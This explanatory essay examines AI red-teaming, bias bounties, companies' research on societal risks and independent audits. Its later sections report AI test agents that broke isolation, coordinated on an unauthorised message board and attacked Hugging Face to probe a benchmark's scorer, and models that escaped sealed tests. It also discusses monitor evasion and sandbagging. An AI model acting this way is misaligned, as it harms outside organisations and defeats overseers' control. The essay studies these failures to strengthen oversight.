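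A one-day repair is impressive compared with the unanswered e-mails and open-ended waits other researchers have described. But the figure comes from OpenAI and concerns two security holes, which are often easier to close than a whole class of jailbreaks. A researcher without government backing might not get the same response.

A count of flaws can leave out the most useful thing skilled testers learn. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan* reports that FAR.AI spent 40 hours on ChatGPT Agent and found only three partial vulnerabilities. FAR.AI still criticised the safeguards for relying heavily on monitoring the agent while it reasoned and used tools. It thought the whole defence might fail if an attacker compromised that monitoring.

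Companies give governments access to their models voluntarily and can withdraw it. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that Anthropic did not give the British institute its Mythos 5.1 model before release. Earlier tests had led Anthropic to change its defences. The institute may still find flaws in Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic can fix them only after customers have started using it.

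### Who designs the test

In August 2023, soon after the first White House commitments, more than 2,200 people at the DEF CON hacking conference took turns attacking models from eight organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Each person had 50 minutes and a list of 21 tasks, such as making a model reveal a hidden credit card number.

*AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* (Friedler, Singh and colleagues, 2023) reports that judges accepted about half of the submissions. This shows that people given less than an hour could make leading models misbehave in ways their makers had tried to prevent. The figure is not the models' failure rate, because it leaves out every attempt that participants chose not to submit.

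The fixed tasks made the results easy to judge, since everyone can agree on whether a model has revealed a credit card number. But participants could not earn credit for finding a danger the organisers had not thought of, so some said the event was not really red-teaming. Friedler and colleagues conclude that red-teaming works best on well-defined flaws and poorly on contested ideas such as fairness, where people will disagree about whether an output is a failure. They also warn against using red-teaming as "a seal of approval".

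Other exercises had goals that were too broad. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) studied six exercises, including DEF CON and the companies' own tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and early versions of Claude. Many had goals as broad as finding "harmful" behaviour. The organisers hoped that a varied group would explore many different risks, but testers with little time often repeated whichever attack worked most easily. Crowdworkers had about 30 to 50 minutes for each task, while experts in two of the cases worked for six or seven months.

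The flaws a company finds therefore depend partly on whom it chooses as testers. A group of biologists may never notice that a chatbot gives bad legal advice, and a crowd of testers with half an hour each is unlikely to find a difficult biological jailbreak. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticizes companies more broadly for concentrating on technical flaws in models and neglecting the larger systems and settings in which people use them.

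Feffer and colleagues also found no common standard for reporting. Organisers published examples of harmful behaviour in only half of the cases, including one full set of 38,961 attacks. No organiser gave the complete cost. Every exercise found problems, but none led a company to withhold its model, and readers often could not tell whether the company had fixed the problems. Staff may hesitate to recommend blocking their employer's product, and outsiders who recommend it usually cannot enforce it.

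Outsiders who do this work may not be free to talk about it either. IEEE Spectrum, a technology magazine, reported that companies tend to hire contractors who sign NDAs, and to describe the results only in broad terms. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024) argues that the public knows very little about who does the work or what values guide it.

This secrecy makes selective reporting possible. Suppose a defence has a one-in-three chance of getting through any one exercise without testers finding a universal jailbreak. A company that runs four exercises has about an 80% chance of at least one clean result. If it publishes only that one, readers will think the defence is much stronger than it is. None of these sources shows that a company has done this, but a reader who sees one result needs to know how many exercises the company ran.

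Companies can fairly answer part of this criticism by pointing out that publishing every successful attack would help attackers. Feffer and colleagues accept this, but say a company could at least publish its red-teaming costs and the important risks it did not test. They say that treating red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", but they do not dismiss the practice. In all six cases, it exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

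Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about red-teaming, but argues that it can go beyond standard tests of a model by imitating real attacks on the whole product. The programming error in Anthropic's bounty supports that argument, since a test of the filters alone would have missed it.

Practice has also improved since 2023. In its two papers, Anthropic states the target, the scoring threshold, the effort and the number of failures, and discloses facts that count against its headline claim. Still, Anthropic chose the participants, wrote the questions and used language models to grade the answers. The British institute is independent of the companies, but it does not name the models in its comparison of ten minutes with seven hours, so customers can't tell which one to avoid.

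### How to read a claim that a model withstood red-teaming

A reader can judge such a claim by asking six questions. Each one the company leaves unanswered is a reason to trust the claim less. The table applies the questions to the claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak in Anthropic's first classifier bounty.

| Question | What makes a result more convincing | Anthropic's first classifier bounty |
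|---|---|---|
| Who tested? | Skilled people, including specialists in the harm, whom the company did not choose alone | About 183 active participants, from 405 whom Anthropic selected |
| What access did they have? | At least as much as a determined attacker could get, plus knowledge of the defences | Use of the guarded model and a description of its defences |
| How long did they work? | Many skilled hours per person, with the time to each success | About 4,720 hours over two months, or 26 per active participant |
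| Which version did they attack? | The one that customers use, with the same filters and settings | A prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic |
| What counted as success? | A threshold set in advance, with partial successes reported too | Answers to all ten questions at half the detail of an unguarded model; nine reports answered more than six |
| Who may publish? | The testers, without needing the company's consent | Anthropic researchers and a few outside co-authors wrote the published account |

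## What became of the pledge to research societal risks?

The companies promised to prioritize research on societal risks such as discrimination. They have since published some, but they choose the questions, hold most of the data and decide what to release. Attempts to pay outsiders for evidence of bias have been small and rare.

### Why one bad answer proves so little

Suppose employers use a model to screen job applications, and it recommends interviews for 50% of the men and 48% of equally qualified women. No single rejection reveals the gap, because the model also rejects half of the men. But if a million women apply, they lose 20,000 interviews.

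A tester who wants to detect this gap must first decide how much error to accept. Researchers often allow a 5% chance of a false alarm when no gap exists (a 5% two-sided test) and want an 80% chance of detecting a gap that does exist (80% power). If *p₁* and *p₂* are the two groups' rates of favourable answers, the tester needs roughly this many cases in each group:

*(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²*

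The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the power. With rates of 50% and 48%, the sum is 7.84 × 0.4996 ÷ 0.0004, or about 9,800 cases per group. Smaller gaps quickly become much more expensive to find:

| Favourable answers in the two groups | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | about 385 |
| 50% and 45% | about 1,560 |
| 50% and 48% | about 9,800 |
| 50% and 49% | about 39,200 |

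A tester who can query the model directly may need far fewer cases, because she can send each application twice, changing only the name from a man's to a woman's. Suppose the model favours the man in 3% of pairs, favours the woman in 1%, and treats them alike in the rest. The gap is still two points, but about 780 pairs would be enough to detect it.

That experiment would show how the model treats invented applicants under the tester's own instructions. Real employers may write different instructions, add their own filters or overrule the model. To find out what happened to real applicants, a researcher needs records of real use, which the developer and its customers hold.

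Some societal harms don't appear in a model's outputs. A model that drafts excellent contracts may put junior lawyers out of work, and the evidence would be in employment records. A bug bounty can't reward such a finding, because nobody can submit an output that demonstrates it.

### Twitter's bias bounty

Bounty organisers have tried harder to fit bias into their model than any other societal risk. In autumn 2020, Twitter users complained that the site's cropping tool, which chose which part of a photo to show in previews, favoured white faces. Twitter's researchers confirmed racial and gender bias, and the company partly shut the tool down. The investigation took eight months, according to Tech Brew (2021). Kyra Yee, who worked on it, said its scope was limited, partly because it had reduced race to Black and white.

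Twitter then asked outsiders to find what its own study had missed. From 30 July to 6 August 2021, it gave anyone with a HackerOne account the model and the code that turned the model's predictions into crops. Four judges scored the entries on factors such as the kind of harm, its severity, the number of people affected and the strength of the evidence. Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, said in Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021) that writing this rubric was the hardest part. Her team found very little earlier work that broke bias down into separate harms and put a value on each.

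The contest drew more than 30 entries and awarded five of them a total of $7,000, with $3,500 for first place. Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* describes the results. The winner altered faces and found that the model was more likely to choose slimmer, younger, lighter-skinned and more feminine ones. Other winners showed that it rarely picked out people with white hair, favoured English over Arabic script in memes, and favoured emojis with lighter skin.

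The winner's method resembles the paired job applications. By changing one face and comparing the scores, he could expose a bias without waiting for a pattern to emerge from ordinary photos. He could do this because Twitter had released the model. An outsider would have had a harder time testing a closed product.

Twitter had begun moving away from automatic cropping in May, before the bounty, so the bounty did not cause it to drop the tool. The company promised to use the rubric in its internal risk assessments and hoped that others who had trained models on the same public eye-tracking data would learn from the findings.

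Kendra Clarke of Twitter's ethics team said at the awards ceremony that finding all these biases would have taken the team a year. Kayser-Bril pointed out in *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* that Twitter got this work for about two weeks of a software engineer's wages, while roughly 25 entrants got nothing. He contrasted the prizes with an average of more than $10,000 for a security flaw. That figure looks too high as a general average, since the Chrome and Firefox bounties paid about $1,200 and $3,000 on average in their early years. His stronger objection is that Twitter opened a relatively unimportant algorithm and kept closed the ones that order people's timelines and match them with advertisements.

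The winner, Kulynych, told The Next Web (2021) that a week was too short for rigour, although he thought early warnings with imperfect proof were better than leaving harmful software in use for years. He also noted that algorithmic harms often come from a product's design rather than from mistakes. If an algorithm spreads clickbait because its owner wants more clicks, there is no bug to fix, and the owner would have to accept fewer clicks to reduce the harm.

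### What a bias bounty needs

Josh Kenway and colleagues examined the Twitter contest in *Bug Bounties For Algorithmic Harms?* (2022), a report from the Algorithmic Justice League. They saw potential value in the contest but criticised the rubric for giving more points to harms that affected more people. This encouraged entrants to look for mild harms to millions of users before severe harms to a small group, such as trans people. They also regretted that Twitter had not published the winners' scores or rewarded the users who first raised the problem.

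Kenway and colleagues argued more broadly that finding harm is only useful if a company can do something about it. Security teams already have staff and procedures for sorting reports and repairing flaws, and the researchers argued that companies need similar "digestive systems" for algorithmic harm. Twitter's existing procedures did not cover such reports. When it announced the contest, the company warned that it would close any bias report sent to its regular security bounty as "Not Applicable".

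Kenway and colleagues found that bounty platforms usually let companies withhold reports, and depend on those companies for income. They therefore recommended that bias programmes guarantee some form of public disclosure (summarised in Smith 2022). Secrecy is less justified for bias reports than for security holes, because disclosing that a hiring tool marks down older applicants helps those applicants a lot and gives an attacker little.

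### The contests that followed

Kucenko, Dennler and He (2025), in *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, searched for every bias bounty up to November 2024 and found five programmes, all run by American organisations. One of them, from the bounty firm Bugcrowd, is a private service for its customers. The other four were public, and the non-profit Humane Intelligence, which Chowdhury leads, has continued its series into 2026:

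| Contest | What entrants worked on | Prize money | What is known about changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2021 | Its own cropping model | $7,000 | Twitter was already phasing the tool out |
| Bias Buccaneers, 2022 | New models for labelling artificial faces | $16,000 | The contest tested no company's product |
| US Defense Department, 2024 | An open-source chatbot | $24,000 | Kucenko and colleagues report no repair |
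| Humane Intelligence, 2024 | Data sets on chatbot errors, extremist images and tree planting | About $10,000 per contest | The contests provided data, not a company's model |
| Humane Intelligence, 2026 | Gaps in public map data | $10,000 | The contest tests no company's AI model |

The Defense Department's contest came closest to testing the kind of system the AI companies sell. Its dates were 29 January to 27 February, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon's new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024). Entrants looked for discriminatory answers that could matter in the department's work. The winner, Keith Hoodlet, found that the system discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that superior officers were men. The department promised a second contest, but Kucenko and colleagues could find no information about it.

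The newest contest has moved further from AI models. In Zindi's *Bias Bounty Mapping Equity Challenge*, which runs from August to October 2026, entrants compare public maps with other records to see whether the places most exposed to fire, heat and drought are also the worst mapped. Every entry receives a fairness score, but that score does not affect its leaderboard rank. The contest may improve disaster planning, but it does not test chatbots for discrimination.

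A separate 2026 contest tests language models in African languages. Tech.africa's *GSMA and Zindi launch AI safety challenge to stress-test language models* puts the contest's prize pool at $5,000. It is more a safety contest than a bias bounty, but the organisers plan to turn the results into a benchmark. Developers could then run the same tests on later models, which they could not do with a list of prize-winning reports.

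Universities can also hold contests. Penn State's *Competition helps expose demographic and cultural biases in generative AI tools* describes one in which students and staff looked for bias in popular products. When someone asked the image generator Midjourney for computer scientists winning an award, it showed almost only younger white men. A university can publicise such a result but cannot require the developer to act on it.

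Kucenko and colleagues concluded that Twitter was still the only company to have held a bias bounty for its own AI tool. Their search could easily have missed companies, such as Skyscanner, that accept bias reports through an ordinary bounty. But the organisers they found did not include any of the five large developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), all of which run bounties for other flaws.

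*An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) proposed a contest in which successful entries update the model while the contest is running. An entrant identifies a group for which the model performs badly and submits a better model for that group. Software tests the submission on data the entrant has not seen and, if it confirms the improvement, adds it to the original model. If a group makes up 5% of cases and the new model cuts the group's error rate from 30% to 20%, the overall error rate falls by half a percentage point.

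The payment can depend on the size of both the group and the improvement, so small groups may again attract less effort. The method also needs an agreed measure of error and cannot correct for people missing from the data. It is much better suited to a model that predicts loan defaults than to a chatbot that gives career advice, because people may disagree about the right advice.

### What companies publish

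Few outsiders look for bias in AI companies' products, so most evidence has to come from the companies' own researchers. Anthropic has the most visible programme. In March 2026 it formed the Anthropic Institute, under its co-founder Jack Clark, from three teams: one tests the limits of its models' capabilities, one studies how people use AI, and one works on economics. In May, Anthropic (2026) listed four research areas for the institute: AI's spread through the economy, threats and resilience, AI systems "in the wild", and the use of AI in AI research. Discrimination is not one of the four, although research on AI in use could include it.

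AI companies can use their own records to study societal risks. In one study, Anthropic's researchers analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for signs that the model might distort users' perceptions or reinforce harmful beliefs, according to The New Indian Express' *AI insiders warn of existential risks and human cost*. They found severe risks in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, which could still mean almost 1,500 conversations in the sample.

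Riskier exchanges were more common on personal topics, and users often rated them more favourably. A person who is happy with a harmful answer has no reason to report it, so a bounty or feedback button would tend to miss these cases. An outsider without the conversation records could not have measured how common they were.

Even Anthropic's own tools may not cover all of its customers. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) noted in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that Clio, Anthropic's privacy-preserving system for analysing conversations, covered people who used the Claude app but not businesses that used the model through its API. Clio would not have covered, for example, a company that used Claude through the API to screen job applicants.

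OpenAI also has an economic research team, which it says studies how people use AI and where benefits and disruption are appearing. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was disbanding its AGI Readiness team, which had worked on preparing for much more capable AI, and moving its economic researchers elsewhere in the company.

The study by Strauss and colleagues gives the best overview for Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta. The researchers collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by those three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and six leading American universities. From these they picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, based on titles and abstracts and with the help of a language model. When a paper had authors from several institutions, they credited each institution in proportion to its share of the authors.

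On that measure, Google DeepMind published 969 papers on generative AI, Microsoft 369, and Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic between 62 and 64 each. The companies devoted 16% of their papers to safety and reliability, compared with 12% for universities. But they concentrated on alignment (training models to behave as intended) and on testing before release. Research on ethics and bias came mostly from universities.

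The researchers also searched all the generative AI papers for words connected with risky uses and effects:

| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Invented facts and coding errors | 28 | 24 |
| Persuasion, flattery and other behavioural effects | 16 | 6 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 | 5 |
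| Audits, standards and disclosure | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright and the sources of data | 3 | 2 |

These subjects made up 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'. Strauss and colleagues found no paper in either group on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. At the time, the chatbot company Character.ai faced lawsuits alleging that its bots had encouraged self-harm among teenagers who had formed romantic attachments to them.

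The companies published some work on how people and institutions use AI. Strauss and colleagues mention Google DeepMind's studies of models in their social setting, Microsoft's work on red-teaming finished products, and Anthropic's research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Google DeepMind's research on privacy and security also stands out, and Strauss and colleagues connect it with the company's need to sell secure cloud services.

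This evidence makes the companies' priorities look narrow, but it doesn't show that they ignored everything else. The gap between 4% and 6% is modest, and a word search misses papers that use other terms. The study left out system cards, the reports that accompany new models, and did not collect papers directly from Meta's website. It also ended a year before Anthropic created its institute. Companies could reasonably argue that only they can study some dangers of their unreleased models, while universities can study AI's effects on schools or employers.

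The weak point in that division of labour is access to data. Strauss and colleagues argue that the companies can see how people use their products but have the least reason to publish the harm they find, because records of bias or manipulation could help someone sue them. University researchers are freer to publish but must often rely on press reports or small collections of old conversations.

### Disputes over unwelcome findings

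The strongest public complaint about economic research comes from OpenAI's staff. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* quotes a WIRED report in which four unnamed people said the company had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's possible harm to the economy. They said this was part of why at least two members of the economic research team left.

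One of the two was Tom Cunningham, an economist who left in September 2025. According to sources cited in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, he wrote in a farewell message that the team faced a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm".

OpenAI replied that it had only widened the team's scope. In the extracts in Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, the company described the team's analysis as rigorous and mentioned disruption as well as benefits. An internal message differed from this reply. Its writer did not object to discussing hard subjects, but argued that OpenAI was also "an actor in the world" that people expected to take responsibility for outcomes, and urged staff to "build the solutions".

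A company can reasonably look for solutions to job losses, but preventing researchers from publishing evidence of the losses until they have a solution would be a problem. The public accounts quoted here do not identify a study that OpenAI altered or withheld, and most rely on unnamed sources. Cunningham's departure and message make the complaint more credible, but they do not show how often the company discouraged publication.

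KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had dismissed three employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They alleged that the company had punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outsiders. Balesni wrote that the company accused him in his exit call of talking too much to third-party safety organisations. He denied sharing any confidential technology.

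OpenAI denied the allegations, saying that the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that it remained committed to bringing in outside evaluators. The public statements do not show who is right. The three worked on safety and on making models follow human intentions, so their case is not direct evidence about research on jobs or discrimination. But they warned that the dismissals were having a chilling effect on former colleagues, and employees who study societal risks could be deterred too.

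Google DeepMind faces a similar complaint. In November 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reported growing frustration among its London employees over legally binding confidentiality rules. The A.V. Club covered the same complaint in *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. Such rules make it harder for the public to learn whether Google has suppressed any findings, though they do not prove that it has.

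Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's published research fell particularly steeply between 2023 and 2024. They cite reporting that the company may have held work back for competitive reasons, and suggest that its shift from pure research towards the Gemini products also contributed. Either factor could reduce publication on societal risks even if nobody at the company wanted to hide bad news.

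Companies do sometimes publish findings that make them look bad, as Anthropic did with its study of distorted beliefs. Twitter did the same with its bounty. Platformer's *How Twitter got research right* reported that Chowdhury presented the results publicly at DEF CON and praised the people who had found them. Twitter was already giving up the cropping tool, which made this easier. It would be harder for a company to publish evidence against a product that earns most of its revenue.

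### What would make the pledge checkable

To "prioritize" something means to put it ahead of something else, so a company that wants credit for keeping the pledge should publish a budget. The Anthropic Institute had about 30 staff when it began, according to The Decoder. Most companies disclose less than that, but the figure includes the red team and is hard to interpret without a comparison. If a company increases its spending on societal research from $10 million to $12 million while its total research budget doubles, societal research has become a lower priority. The company would also have to define societal research and keep the definition the same from year to year.

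Without access to usage data, outsiders find it hard to judge money spent inside the company. Strauss and colleagues propose a secure system that would provide privacy-protected records of use, technical records of how the AI produced its answers, and details of each model's version and training. Verified academics would receive limited samples, and regulators could demand more. Researchers and companies would both need legal protection.

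Limits on those samples could hide differences between groups. Suppose 5% of users belong to a minority group, and a researcher wants to detect the same two-point gap between them and everyone else. A random sample would need about 103,000 cases to include enough people from the smaller group, so a researcher limited to 10,000 would probably miss the gap. Chat records also rarely state a person's race or disability, and noise added to protect privacy could obscure small differences. For some questions, researchers would do better to recruit volunteers who agree to share their conversations and background.

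Access is much less useful if the company can veto the results. Strauss and colleagues note that academic partnerships typically require corporate approval before publication. A contract could instead give the company 30 days to remove personal data and trade secrets, but no power over the conclusions. The company could also register each internal study's question and planned completion date before the study starts. If it registered 12 studies on job losses and published four, anyone could ask about the other eight.

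The last requirement is a duty to respond. A company that received good evidence of the two-point gap in job interviews would have to state, within a fixed time, whether it could reproduce the result and what it would change. If it refused to act, it would have to publish its reasons. If it claimed to have closed the gap, it would have to repeat the test with a sample large enough to detect a gap of the original size.

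## How far can bounties and red-teaming stand in for an independent audit?

Bounties and red-teaming can replace the part of an independent audit that involves attacking a model, but not most of the rest. An audit is also meant to check claims that the public would otherwise have to take on trust, such as a company's announcement that it has doubled its spending on societal research or that it repairs every serious jailbreak within a week. Because bounties and red-teaming cost less than an audit and already exist, a company may be tempted to offer them instead.

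*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for auditing the leading developers. Auditors would use confidential information to verify a company's safety and security claims and to compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. Some of the authors work for organisations that already assess AI companies, such as METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, so they may gain if demand for audits grows. But they specify what each kind of audit would miss.

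The last column of this table describes audits as they propose them:

| | Bug bounty | Invited red-team | Government test | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the examiner? | Outsiders volunteer; private programmes select them | The company | The government, if the company agrees to a test | Often the company; a regulator or insurer could do it instead |
| What can the examiner see? | Mostly what a customer sees | What the company provides, sometimes an unreleased model | Sometimes unreleased models and details of safeguards | Records, staff and internal systems as well as models |
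| Who sets the criteria? | The company | The company, at times with the testers | The government body | Laws, standards and the company's own policies |
| What does it cover? | Flaws within the published scope | Selected models and harms | Selected models and harms, often national security risks | At higher levels, the whole company |
| Who pays? | The company, for each accepted flaw | Usually the company | Taxpayers | Often the company; a levy or insurers could pay instead |
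| Who sees the result? | The company; others as its rules allow | The company; the public as the contract allows | The company and the government; the public sees a selection | The board sees everything; the public sees a summary |
| What follows a failure? | A reward, and a repair if the company chooses | A repair or delay if the company chooses | Advice that the company may reject | An unfavourable opinion, and penalties if a law or contract provides them |

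Arrangements vary within each column. OpenAI has given outside groups early versions of its models since GPT-4 and lets them apply their own methods. The Future of Life Institute (2025) described an arrangement in which evaluators could publish independently, but only after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted their work.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025) distinguishes outsiders who test a model with their own methods from outsiders who check how the developer ran its tests and whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusions. Bounty hunters do only the first kind of work. They can show that a safeguard fails, but they can't tell whether the company ran the internal tests it described or left out bad results.

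### What a bounty hunter cannot check

Suppose a researcher reports a jailbreak, and the company pays her and announces that it has fixed the flaw. She can try the jailbreak again on the public product, but she can't find out whether the company also fixed the version it sells to a government agency, whether the model now in training has the same weakness, or whether ten similar reports remain unanswered. An auditor with access to the company's systems and records could check all three.

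An auditor can also report that a company refused her access. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company does so without good reason, as financial auditors may do. A bounty hunter who cannot reach a system submits nothing, just as she would if she had tested it and found no flaws.

They warn against what they call *abstraction errors*, in which someone examines one part of a company correctly and draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. They describe four ways this can happen:

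- A company's best-known model may be well protected while its staff use a riskier one internally.
- A company may add a tool or loosen a filter after a test, so the result no longer describes the product.
- A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still help cause harm as part of an agent that carries out a long series of steps.
- A company may protect its public service well but store its model weights carelessly. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the company's filters.

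A bounty on the public chatbot could produce accurate results and still mislead people about all four.

Invited testers can sometimes examine systems that someone with only a customer account could not. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. But Anthropic decided which systems to open, so the exercise could not show whether the others were any safer.

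### What investigators learned about the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. A public bounty would probably not have given warning, because the failure happened inside OpenAI's internal testing.

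METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, then reviewed the incident. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Outsiders could not have reconstructed this without OpenAI's internal records, so the review is good evidence for giving investigators deep access.

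METR was less certain about the motive, but judged that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the benchmark's scoring program worked, not at stealing the answers. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* described the agents more simply as trying to cheat. Investigators can see from the logs what the agents wrote and did, but they have to infer why.

Reconstructing one attack also can't show how often OpenAI's agents misbehave in less visible ways. According to Tom's Guide, METR has proposed that investigators of such incidents examine transcripts, interview employees and study the training conditions that may have encouraged the behaviour. This would come closer to an audit, because it would cover the company's decisions as well as the agents' actions. But an audit would also have to look at periods when nothing had visibly gone wrong, and here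 the investigators arrived only after another company had been harmed.

METR has since begun a similar investigation at Anthropic, whose models had escaped from supposedly sealed cybersecurity tests and entered other organisations' systems.

### What an audit can miss

Auditors work from set criteria, so they can miss a flaw that nobody has anticipated. Outsiders taking part in bounties or red-teaming will try things that no checklist contains. In the Chromium and Firefox bounties, outsiders found different kinds of flaws than the makers' own staff did. Brundage and colleagues accept that loosely structured red-teaming remains "essential for discovering novel vulnerabilities", and they want attacks on the model to be a core part of any audit of misuse or security.

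An audit could therefore examine the bounty program itself. Suppose a company receives 400 jailbreak reports in a year. The auditor picks 30 at random and follows each one from arrival to repair. She checks whether anyone answered, whether the severity grade matched the rubric, and whether the repair works in every version of the model.

If the company mishandled 10% of its reports, an auditor who reads 30 randomly chosen files has about a 96% chance of finding at least one bad case. If it mishandled only 2%, her chance falls to about 45%, so a small sample is much better at exposing general neglect than a rare cover-up. The auditor could still answer questions that no bounty participant can, because participants see only their own reports and an NDA may bar them from discussing those.

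The auditor could then publish what share of the sample the company had handled properly, without revealing any jailbreaks. That would remove much of the conflict between secrecy and accountability in the biology bounties.

### How sure an auditor can be

The word "audit" could describe anything from a three-week test to permanent inspection. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much to trust a result. Their cost estimates are very rough:

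| Level | Time and cost | Access | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in the company's documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Several systems without their safeguards, incident records and staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of good test results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
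| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model, process and decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records and inspections of hardware and premises | Even fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

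A bounty or red-team exercise can come fairly close to the model testing at level 1. Brundage and colleagues' example of a level 1 conclusion is that auditors spent three weeks testing a system and found no evidence that it could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A good red team could report almost the same thing. But their example for level 2 is that auditors repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that it had followed its rules for releasing the model, which no one could establish just by attacking a chatbot.

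They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 not yet feasible. So for now, even a good audit would provide little protection against a company determined to deceive its auditors.

METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models was, in their view, among the first audits at level 1. METR lists the evidence behind the report, including test results, the behaviour of released models and information about safeguards. METR also saw an unredacted version, so it could tell the public whether Anthropic's redactions were reasonable. Readers of a red-team summary rarely get even that much help in judging what a company has left out.

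Researchers disagree about how much access an auditor needs. An auditor with *black-box access* can send inputs to a model and read its outputs, but can't look inside. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that this is the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box tests show how the system behaves in practice, work on any kind of model, and carry less risk than stronger forms of access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that a rigorous audit requires more access than this.

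These positions are compatible, since a minimum may not be enough. If a model fails a test of hacking skill, it may lack the skill or it may be *sandbagging* (deliberately doing badly). The outputs could look the same either way. An auditor who can examine the model's internal signals, or retrain it to do its best, has a better chance of telling which explanation is right. For a simpler question, such as whether a chatbot gives women worse career advice, an auditor may need only thousands of ordinary queries.

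### Who pays the auditor?

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) treats auditing as a system to be designed, and one of the most important design choices is who hires the auditor. A company that can choose and pay its auditor can also replace one who reports problems. The best evidence here on what happens when companies no longer choose and pay their auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

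High-polluting plants there had to hire a private firm every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. Despite these safeguards, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found the system "largely corrupted" in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, far less than a proper one usually cost, so some auditors probably didn't take all the measurements.

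The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
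- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' more closely earned more.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed pollution below the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new system cut the rate of such false reports by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

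Average pollution from the plants also fell under the new system, by a modest 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most to lose from an accurate report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for the worst polluters and could have their electricity cut off.

### How much of Gujarat applies to AI?

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries. They also introduced the four parts as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. A government that copied only the central payment might get a much smaller effect.

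The conflict of interest exists in AI as well. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, avoid depending on one client, and wait before moving between an audit firm and the company it audits. These rules are sensible, but Gujarat had formal safeguards too, and they failed while plants could still choose and pay their auditors.

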